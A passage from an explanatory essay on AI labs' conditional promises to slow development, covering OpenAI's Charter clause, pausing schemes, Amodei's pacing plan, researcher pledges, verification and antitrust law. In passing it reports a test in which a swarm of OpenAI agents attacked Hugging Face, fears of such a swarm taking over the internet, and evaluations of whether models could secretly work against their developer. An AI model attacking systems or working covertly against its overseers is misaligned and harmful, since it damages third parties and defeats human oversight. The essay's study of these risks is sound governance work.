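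OpenAI may also escape the promise if it has already built AGI, because no rival could then do so first. The clause would have lapsed without OpenAI having to help anybody. On 3 September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for the model GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", and said he personally thought "we're there." The newsletter Tech Trenches (2026) objected that the launch materials did not show that the model met the Charter's definition of AGI, and left out results from OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. Brockman left it to others to decide whether the model qualified and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which would make it a poor trigger for any commitment.

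### Is such a promise worth having?

The main argument for the clause is that people can use it without enforcing it, and these uses don't require a precise trigger. The clause put on record that OpenAI could succeed by letting another developer build AGI first. Brockman made the same point in remarks quoted in the open letter, saying that the goal was for AGI to go well rather than for OpenAI to build it. Amodei could cite the clause in an argument with his chief executive, and two attorneys general could insist on the document that contains it. Not For Private Gain used it to ask OpenAI to publish how it would carry out the promise.

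The clause might also influence rivals, since a developer with a reputation for safety could hope for OpenAI's help instead of its competition. That depends on whether rivals believe the promise, which has become harder as OpenAI has more to give up. In 2018 it would have given up a research programme, but by March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three, despite different legal structures, settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. A company in that position has a strong incentive to judge that its closest rival is not safety-conscious enough, and nobody outside the company has the authority to overrule that judgement.

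OpenAI has since made a general argument for competition that would also count against the clause, although it has not given this as a reason for leaving the clause out of its new principles. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. The argument is convenient for OpenAI, but it addresses a risk that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. The paper's model treats an accident as the only danger, so a single careful team is the safest outcome. If the winner might also abuse its power, a strong competitor is a safeguard, and a merger between the two leading developers would remove it. OpenAI promised in the same Charter not to enable uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power, so before joining a rival it would need some assurance about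 what the rival would do after winning.

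## Offers by AI companies and their staff to slow down if others do

Under OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, one developer would stop competing, whereas most other offers of restraint in the AI industry would have every developer continue more slowly. Few of these offers are full conditional promises. Some are vague about how many rivals must join, and others do not limit the pace of development at all.

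### The 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that all frontier developers pause whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. Each developer would test its models for abilities such as finding security flaws or developing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and publish no related research. The other developers would hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. They could all resume once the danger had been analysed and their models met certain safety thresholds.

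Under this scheme, a bad test result at any one company makes all of them stop, whatever rivals are doing at the time. A company therefore does not fall behind by admitting that it has found a danger, whereas having to pause alone would give it a reason not to look for one.

However, the duty covers only "similar" models, and Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of that word to later research. If the leader's model fails because it is larger than anyone else's, rivals can argue that their smaller models are not similar and catch up while the leader waits. The paper also leaves open how bad a result has to be. Alaga and Schuett want a high bar because pausing is so intrusive, but a bar set too high would miss models the scheme is meant to catch.

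They describe four versions, which differ mainly in what holds the developers to the scheme:

| Version | Who pauses | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Any developer that chooses to | Public pressure |
| Collective agreement | Developers that agreed in advance | The agreement, and the courts if it is a binding contract |
| Shared auditor | Every client of the auditor, if any client's model fails | Each developer's contract with the auditor |
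| Law | Every developer the law covers | Fines or other penalties |

The voluntary version gives a developer no assurance that others will pause too. A collective agreement could work as an assurance contract if it included a threshold. The shared auditor would learn about every failure first-hand and might ease the problem of competition law, which Alaga and Schuett considered a serious obstacle. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

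### What companies and staff offered in 2026

By 2026 the companies were making offers of their own, and some of their employees were considering whether to act without them. The main offers compare as follows:

| Offer | Restraint | Condition | Check | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed researchers' pledge (May) | Stop work on capabilities for some months | Enough researchers at each company pledge | Work email addresses, public tallies | None |
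| Staff statement (July) | None | None | None | None |
| Amodei's first step (September) | None on pace, but access for outside evaluators | None | The evaluators themselves | Loss of reputation |
| Amodei's second step (September) | Shared limits on pace | Companies in democratic countries coordinate, with government support | Outside evaluators | Left to governments |
| White House accord (September) | None on pace, but internal controls and audits | None | External auditors, board committees | None in law |
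| Anthropic's own steps (November) | A 14-day wait before new models help with AI research, and a six-week delay to pretraining | None | Outside evaluators | Loss of reputation |

Only two rows in the table cover restraint that depends on what others do. One is a proposal whose author did not plan to run it, and the other is an outline of an agreement that the companies have yet to negotiate. The steps companies have taken are unconditional and small enough for a company to take alone.

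Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, which tied the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models, originally committed it to pause training if the safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. A revision in February 2026 made pausing depend partly on competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, it may let careless ones take the lead.

In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it would expect to slow or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so. This is roughly a conditional pledge, and requiring verification protects Anthropic from rivals that only pretend to slow down. But "others" could mean one rival or all of them, and saying you expect to slow down is weaker than promising to. Like any offer to match others, the statement also doesn't oblige anyone to go first.

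### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

Amodei's September plan went further in one respect, because it began with something Anthropic would do regardless. Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He thought that by 2026 the models offered plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before they reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

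Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the urgency. AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

In his second step, the one that would limit pace, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The outline does not specify which companies or how many would have to agree, so it has no threshold in the sense of an assurance contract. A rival cannot tell from it whether its own agreement would be enough to make Anthropic slow down, or whether Anthropic would wait for others to agree too.

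Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea within hours. Each company at least learned from their replies that the others were open to slowing down. But a chief executive who agrees that the industry should slow down gives up nothing until somebody specifies by how much and when.

Three weeks later they had a chance to do so. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks companies for four layers of control:

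1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A developer could comply fully and still release a much stronger model every month, if its controls and audits kept up. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They might discuss pace there, but the reported terms do not require it.

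The accord is also unconditional, since the signatories accepted its measures whether or not Congress makes them law. That is reasonable for audits, because a company loses little by accepting them even if its rivals don't. A limit on pace needs a condition far more, because a company that slows down while its rivals don't could lose the lead.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei said the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, now advising Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord still leaves room for later laws. If its outside auditors get enough access, they could also do some of the checking that a real agreement on pace would need.

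### How many researchers would have to pledge?

Under a proposal published online in May 2026, individual researchers, rather than companies, would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough of their peers across all the frontier companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety. The author took the idea partly from biologists who had agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

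This proposal is the closest of the 2026 offers to an assurance contract, though it did not set the threshold. Researchers would first state in a survey the conditions under which they would act. A website would then collect pledges and publish a running tally for each company, with the companies' names hidden.

The suggested list had seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A separate quota for each company prevents the staff of one from stopping while a rival's staff carry on. If each company had 500 researchers and the pledge instead needed half of all 3,500, the staff of four companies could meet that total alone. The other three could then race ahead with full teams.

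Separate quotas create a different problem, because the least willing workforce decides the outcome. If each company had an 80% chance of reaching its quota, independently of the others, there would be a 21% chance that all seven did and an 85% chance that at least five did. But any companies left out might well be the ones that most want to catch up. One reader of the proposal estimated in May that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long halt that their staff didn't join would let them overtake it.

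Within each company, the decision rule for an assurance contract still applies. It does not change when the other companies have quotas too, because a signature makes no difference to anyone unless all the others reach theirs. The chance of success then depends on how much a researcher thinks the slowdown is worth compared with the personal cost. For companies of 500 researchers and a quota of half, the symmetric equilibrium gives:

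| Value of the slowdown to each researcher | Chance that one company reaches its quota | Chance that all seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the personal cost | 95% | 69% |
| 20 times | 65% | 5% |
| 10 times | 29% | 0.02% |

The chance of success in the first row is much higher than in the earlier results for large groups, which assumed that restraint cost half of what it was worth. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could easily value a slowdown at more than a hundred times a few months' pay. If researchers at all seven companies were in the first row, the chance that every company met its quota would be 69%. But if those at one company were more reluctant and fell in the last row, the chance would drop to 21%.

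Personal risks also vary widely. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa who lost the job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at the Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. The quotas might therefore have to differ between companies, but critics could object that a lower quota in China would let the Chinese companies keep working with most of their researchers.

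The proposal protects signers with anonymity before the threshold is met, which makes the pledge hard to check. The website would need to confirm that each signer worked for the company, and the author knew of no risk-free way to do this through a work email address. Hiding the companies' names shields their staff from pressure, but it also prevents researchers elsewhere from learning which company's staff are delaying the walkout. A signer who stayed at work after the walkout began would face no penalty, and colleagues might never know that person had signed.

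The slowdown might also be smaller by the time enough people had pledged. If AI systems do more of the research and progress depends mainly on computing power, a company could lose half its researchers and slow down by much less than half. The author accepted that it might soon be too late for such a pledge, but argued that even a failed attempt would be informative, because researchers' refusal to commit under any conditions would strengthen the case for government regulation.

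Many more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatories when it launched in July, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. No signatory promised to stop or slow any work, and the statement had no threshold because no action depended on the number of signatures.

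The public list of signatories may still have made an agreement easier to reach. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms." A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may refuse to pledge because they think colleagues disagree, and seeing more than a thousand names weakens that belief. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

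### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November Amodei proposed a five-part law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company's own opinion and is not conditional on what rivals do.

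Under the speed limit, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version immediately, as an experiment, and would also delay pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays to two milestones:

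| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period applies again with each new model, at the point where one generation of AI would start to speed up development of the next.

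These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they overstate the benefit of the waiting periods. The 14-day figures depend on the experiment continuing throughout the period of rapid progress, and the longer version would have to start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements. If a rival without a waiting period reached a milestone first, Anthropic's restraint would also delay that milestone for the world by less than it delayed Anthropic.

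The waiting period probably places only a modest burden on Anthropic and has little direct benefit. It may be more useful as practice. A company that has tried a waiting period can tell legislators which uses of a model are hard to separate from AI research, and can show rivals that the rule can work. Lifland also sees value in practicing, and his group supports the principle but wants a longer wait.

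Lifland disagrees with Amodei more sharply about who has to take part. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. A coalition of American companies might therefore reach the threshold *k* on Amodei's view, but on Lifland's it would fall short even if they cooperated fully.

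### Should a careful company stop first?

Debate over whether to wait until others agree had revived a few weeks earlier, after the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Alexander describes supporters of SURA as believing that, whether or not anyone else stops, safety-minded companies must stop, their safety-minded employees should quit, and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. He also says they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

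Alexander prefers a mutual pause that includes governments, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, the core of his Plan C is a pause that the companies that care most about alignment, meaning making AI act on human values, would arrange among themselves. They would stay ahead for now, stop when AI was close to becoming really dangerous, and use their lead to work on safety before less careful rivals caught up. He thinks that Plan A will probably fail, and that a careful company that stops today gives up its part in Plan C for a slightly better chance of Plan A.

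Whether that trade is bad depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it does. Stopping alone raises the chance of a pause to 15%, but makes Plan C more dangerous if no pause happens. If the chance of survival under Plan C is 60%, stopping is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by less than about 1.8 percentage points. If the chance is 20%, the limit is about 4.1 points. Someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless therefore has much less to lose by stopping.

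In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) gives an economic reason to expect a large loss if the leading companies pause alone. Safety measures take money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which weakens the case for stopping now. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

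The model in *Racing to the Precipice* supports Decker when the leader stops. If the leader drops out in the earlier example with three teams, the next team leads by 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. But the model leaves out two benefits that supporters of stopping care about. The winning AI would arrive later, because a less capable team would build it, and the leader's decision might persuade others to stop.

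Mowshowitz accepts that much of the hope may lie in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks the two plans mostly help each other. He argues that when people leave a company and explain why, the public and governments take the danger more seriously. He thinks extreme forms of stopping could hurt Plan C, but expects moderate ones to help it on balance, though he is unsure.

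#### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

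Under this design, the company still has products to sell and staff to improve them, so it gives up less than a company that closes its research division. It also loses no more of its lead than the length of the pause, which matters most to someone who wants to keep Plan C available. A developer that is six months ahead and pauses for two months still has up to four months of its lead to use for safety work later.

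Irving also argues that companies will not always find it easier to agree to a conditional pause than to a unilateral one. A conditional promise does demand restraint in fewer cases, so any company willing to pause regardless should also be willing to pause if others do. But to keep that promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and on theories about how they will respond, and Irving points out that companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses unilaterally can instead define the pause around its own teams and projects, and adjust the definition later if others join.

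The ambiguity can matter a lot. Suppose four rivals have all slowed down, but a company has only a 60% chance of confirming each one's restraint. If it has promised to slow down once it has confirmed all four, it has only a 13% chance of doing so. If it pauses first, it holds back for the full trial period regardless of what it can confirm.

Irving's pause only partly avoids the problem, because the company must still decide at the end whether the others have followed. If it cannot tell, a company that made a conditional promise carries on, while one that took a limited pause has already stopped and must justify starting again. Its managers may find restarting harder to justify than carrying on, particularly if they have told the public that the work is dangerous. For the same reason, they may be reluctant to pause in the first place.

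The AI Futures Project favours the same sequence for a whole country. Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

#### Who counts as the careful side?

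Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026) draws on one of Alexander's own early ideas, that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Argument is such a method because good evidence helps whoever is right, whereas violence works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because it justifies a company building dangerous AI quickly on the grounds that the company is good and its rivals are not, which every company can believe about itself.

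His objection also exposes a practical weakness in pausing late. If each of five companies considers itself the careful one, each will speed up to gain a lead that it hopes to use for safety work, and none will end up far ahead. The companies would also need to agree on which of them were careful enough to join the pause, just when each had the most to gain by carrying on.

In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange a pause, but denies that the next step should be to press the better side to surrender. He wants nuclear disarmament by treaty, but does not think any country should give up all its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Likewise, he opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms.

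Pace answers with analogies in which the second side's project is itself dangerous. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, so some citizens raise their own army to overthrow the government first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' army or arrest its members too.

The two sets of analogies differ on what a company achieves if it stops and nobody follows. In the payoff table, it achieves nothing and loses *c*. Pace's analogies imply that it does some good, because there is one fewer dangerous project, while Alexander's imply that it does harm, because it leaves the race to worse people. A company that promises to stop only if others do does not have to settle this question. A company that tries Irving's pause and is wrong about the answer faces the consequences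 for a few months at most.

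## Verification, competition law and developers who stay outside

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do must find out whether they have, and its condition is only as reliable as the evidence that they have met it.

### What undetected cheating costs

Suppose *m* companies sign an agreement that works only if all of them hold back. Each has a probability *q* of secretly carrying on without anyone finding out in time. A signer that keeps its word always pays *c*, but it receives *b* only if the other *m* − 1 signers keep theirs. Signing is then worth

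*b*(1 − *q*)^(*m*−1) − *c*

instead of *b* − *c*. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one of them cheats is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*. With a cost of half the benefit, the results are:

| Signers (*m*) | Chance of at least one breach, *q* = 1% | Chance of at least one breach, *q* = 5% | Value of honest signing, *q* = 5% | Highest *q* at which honest signing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
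| 3 | 3% | 14% | 0.40*b* | 29% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 0.31*b* | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 0.13*b* | 7% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | −0.12*b* | 4% |

Without cheating, signing would be worth 0.5*b* in every row. With *q* at 5%, an honest signer in a group of five loses more than a third of that, and one in a group of twenty would do better not to sign. The chance that the other nineteen all restrain is only 38%, the same as if there were no contract and the signer thought each of them 95% likely to restrain. A contract that needs every signature removes the doubt about who will sign, but undetected cheating replaces it with an equal doubt about who will comply.

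*q* is the chance that a signer cheats multiplied by the chance that inspectors miss it. If a signer has a 20% chance of cheating and inspectors miss one cheat in four, *q* is 5%. Better inspection lowers both chances, because a signer is less likely to cheat if it expects inspectors to notice.

The parties could also recruit a spare member. If five companies sign and compliance by any four is enough, an honest signer has a 98.6% chance that at least three of the other four comply. But the agreement then no longer depends on any single signer, so each has a reason to cheat and hope that no other does.

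### What an inspector could measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers measure it after pretraining and often express it as "perplexity". A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

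One problem is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. He also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

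The parties would have to revise a loss limit often. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, developers would have taken almost two years to reach a limit set 0.04 below their latest model's loss, but at the new rate they would take three months.

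A company could also evade the rule while technically complying with it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data. Even then, they might not be able to tell evasion from an honest change of method. Larsen and his co-authors still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because developers could improve a flawed standard later.

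A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days before a new model helps with AI research, is no easier to check, although it looks simpler. According to Lifland (2026) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, auditors would have to establish that the company was not running the new model internally, doing research through the version it sold to customers, or using another company's model instead.

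Almost any rule fails if a company has computers that the auditors do not know about. Lifland therefore wants companies to begin by accounting for all their computing power, or compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job, including who ran it and which chips it used.
2. It separates the jobs that improve AI capabilities from those that do not, such as serving customers, and estimates how much compute was idle.
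3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the report.

In one of their examples, a company spends 64% of its compute on improving capabilities and 19% on serving customers. An agreement could cap the first figure. In their announcement of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

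The random sample is better at exposing large deceptions than small ones. Suppose auditors recognise every mislabelled project they see. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless compute really improves capabilities, a sample of 30 misses it only 4% of the time, but if a fiftieth does, the sample misses it 55% of the time. False accusations are another risk, because each could give the other signers an excuse to leave. Five companies would file 130 fortnightly reports a year. If each report had a 1% chance of wrongly suggesting a breach, there would be a 73% chance of at least one false accusation in a given year.

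Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not stop anyone determined to evade it, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is two fifths over the cap.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to verify any commitment on pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team started work in October with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks,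 and wants evaluators to own no shares in the companies they assess.

METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Under an earlier arrangement, METR had to rely on the company's own report for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it did not remove anything.

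Anthropic can redact confidential information, and it did so extensively in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

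This is awkward for a conditional agreement, because Anthropic's rivals are the readers who most need convincing and also the ones Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from. The rivals would have to trust METR's judgement.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI tailors each assessor's access to the needs of its evaluation. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

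Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz likens it to contract work.

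An agreement on pace would need more than these arrangements provide. Public reports on risk can take weeks or months, but the other signers would need to hear about a breach in time to respond. The evaluators would therefore need the right to alert them directly, without revealing technical secrets. The evaluators would also need similar access at every company, because a company could hide prohibited work wherever they were not allowed to look.

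Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that evaluators could track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. If every signer reported the same measures, each company could compare its rivals' progress with its own without seeing their methods.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

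Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", and agreements to limit output are a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that courts could put a coordinated pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

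Arguing that the pause is for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents catastrophic harm, but a company would take a large risk by relying on that sympathy.

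The legal risk depends on the version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still restricts what another can produce. A formal pact carries the most risk. Features that make a promise credible, such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also help to prove that an agreement exists.

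Even a company that expected to win in court might want to avoid years of litigation and the threat of triple damages and class actions. By 21 September 2026, four AI companies already faced a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported claims that they had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

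Felstead sees a law as the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, obeying would plainly not be a conspiracy. Such a law would also make conditional promises unnecessary among the companies it covered. He considers new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more likely in the near term. The guidance could explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. It would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because state attorneys general could still sue.

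The companies also approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

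Their suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown among the leaders could protect the leaders' position as well as the public. Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department comments on a specific plan in advance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law.

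Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is more plausible for shared safety tests than for a joint limit on output. Companies could probably start developing ways to verify a limit before it is settled whether the law allows them to agree on one.

### How long before outsiders catch up?

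Even a lawful agreement that every signer keeps can fail because of developers who never join. They may be Chinese companies, American companies behind the frontier, or publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Suppose the closest outsider is three months behind the signers and the next closest six. These figures are invented, but they are close to one reader's guess in May that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader.

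These gaps limit how long signers can wait. Let *g* be the gap, in months of progress at normal speed. Suppose the signers slow to a fraction *s* of that speed and the outsiders do not slow at all. After *t* months, the outsiders have advanced by *t* and the signers by *s* × *t*. The outsiders therefore catch up when *t* = *g* + *s* × *t*, or

*t* = *g*/(1 − *s*).

| Signers' speed | Catch-up time if the gap is 3 months | Catch-up time if the gap is 6 months |
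|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 12 months | 24 months |

In this simple model, a coalition can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, however sharply it slows down. If the signers lead by three months, outsiders catch up in three months if the signers stop, or in six if they work at half speed. Either way, the signers give up three months of progress. A lead of three to six months falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

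The real limit could be longer, because the leaders may have stronger models that they have not released, which a comparison of public models would miss. The outsiders might also slow down. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. If the signers worked at three-quarters speed and the outsiders at normal speed, a three-month gap would last 12 months and the signers would delay the frontier by three months. If the outsiders fell to 90% of normal speed, the gap would last 20 months and the delay would be five months.

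Signers might also save up discoveries during the slowdown and use them to pull ahead again afterwards. But Larsen and his co-authors warn that this creates an "overhang" of unused progress. Another developer could steal it, or a signer could break the agreement and advance very quickly.

Which developers an agreement needs therefore depends on how long it must last. With the same invented gaps, a two-month halt might work with only the leading companies. A five-month halt would also need the closest outsider, and a year-long halt would need everyone less than a year behind. A longer slowdown increases *n*, the number of developers whose choices matter, and pushes the threshold *k* towards *n*, because any one of them that stayed out could reach the frontier and undo the benefit.

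Every developer then has a veto, and any signer could cheat. If each member had a 5% chance of cheating undetected, expanding the membership from five to twelve would raise the chance of at least one such breach from 23% to 46%. Open-weight models make this harder because nobody can recall them once they are downloaded. A single developer outside the agreement could publish a model that gives many others a better starting point.

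### Is a coalition of democracies enough?

Export controls on advanced chips could slow outsiders without their consent. If the controls held Chinese developers to half speed, American developers could work at half speed indefinitely and keep their lead. Amodei wants to keep the controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety. He welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

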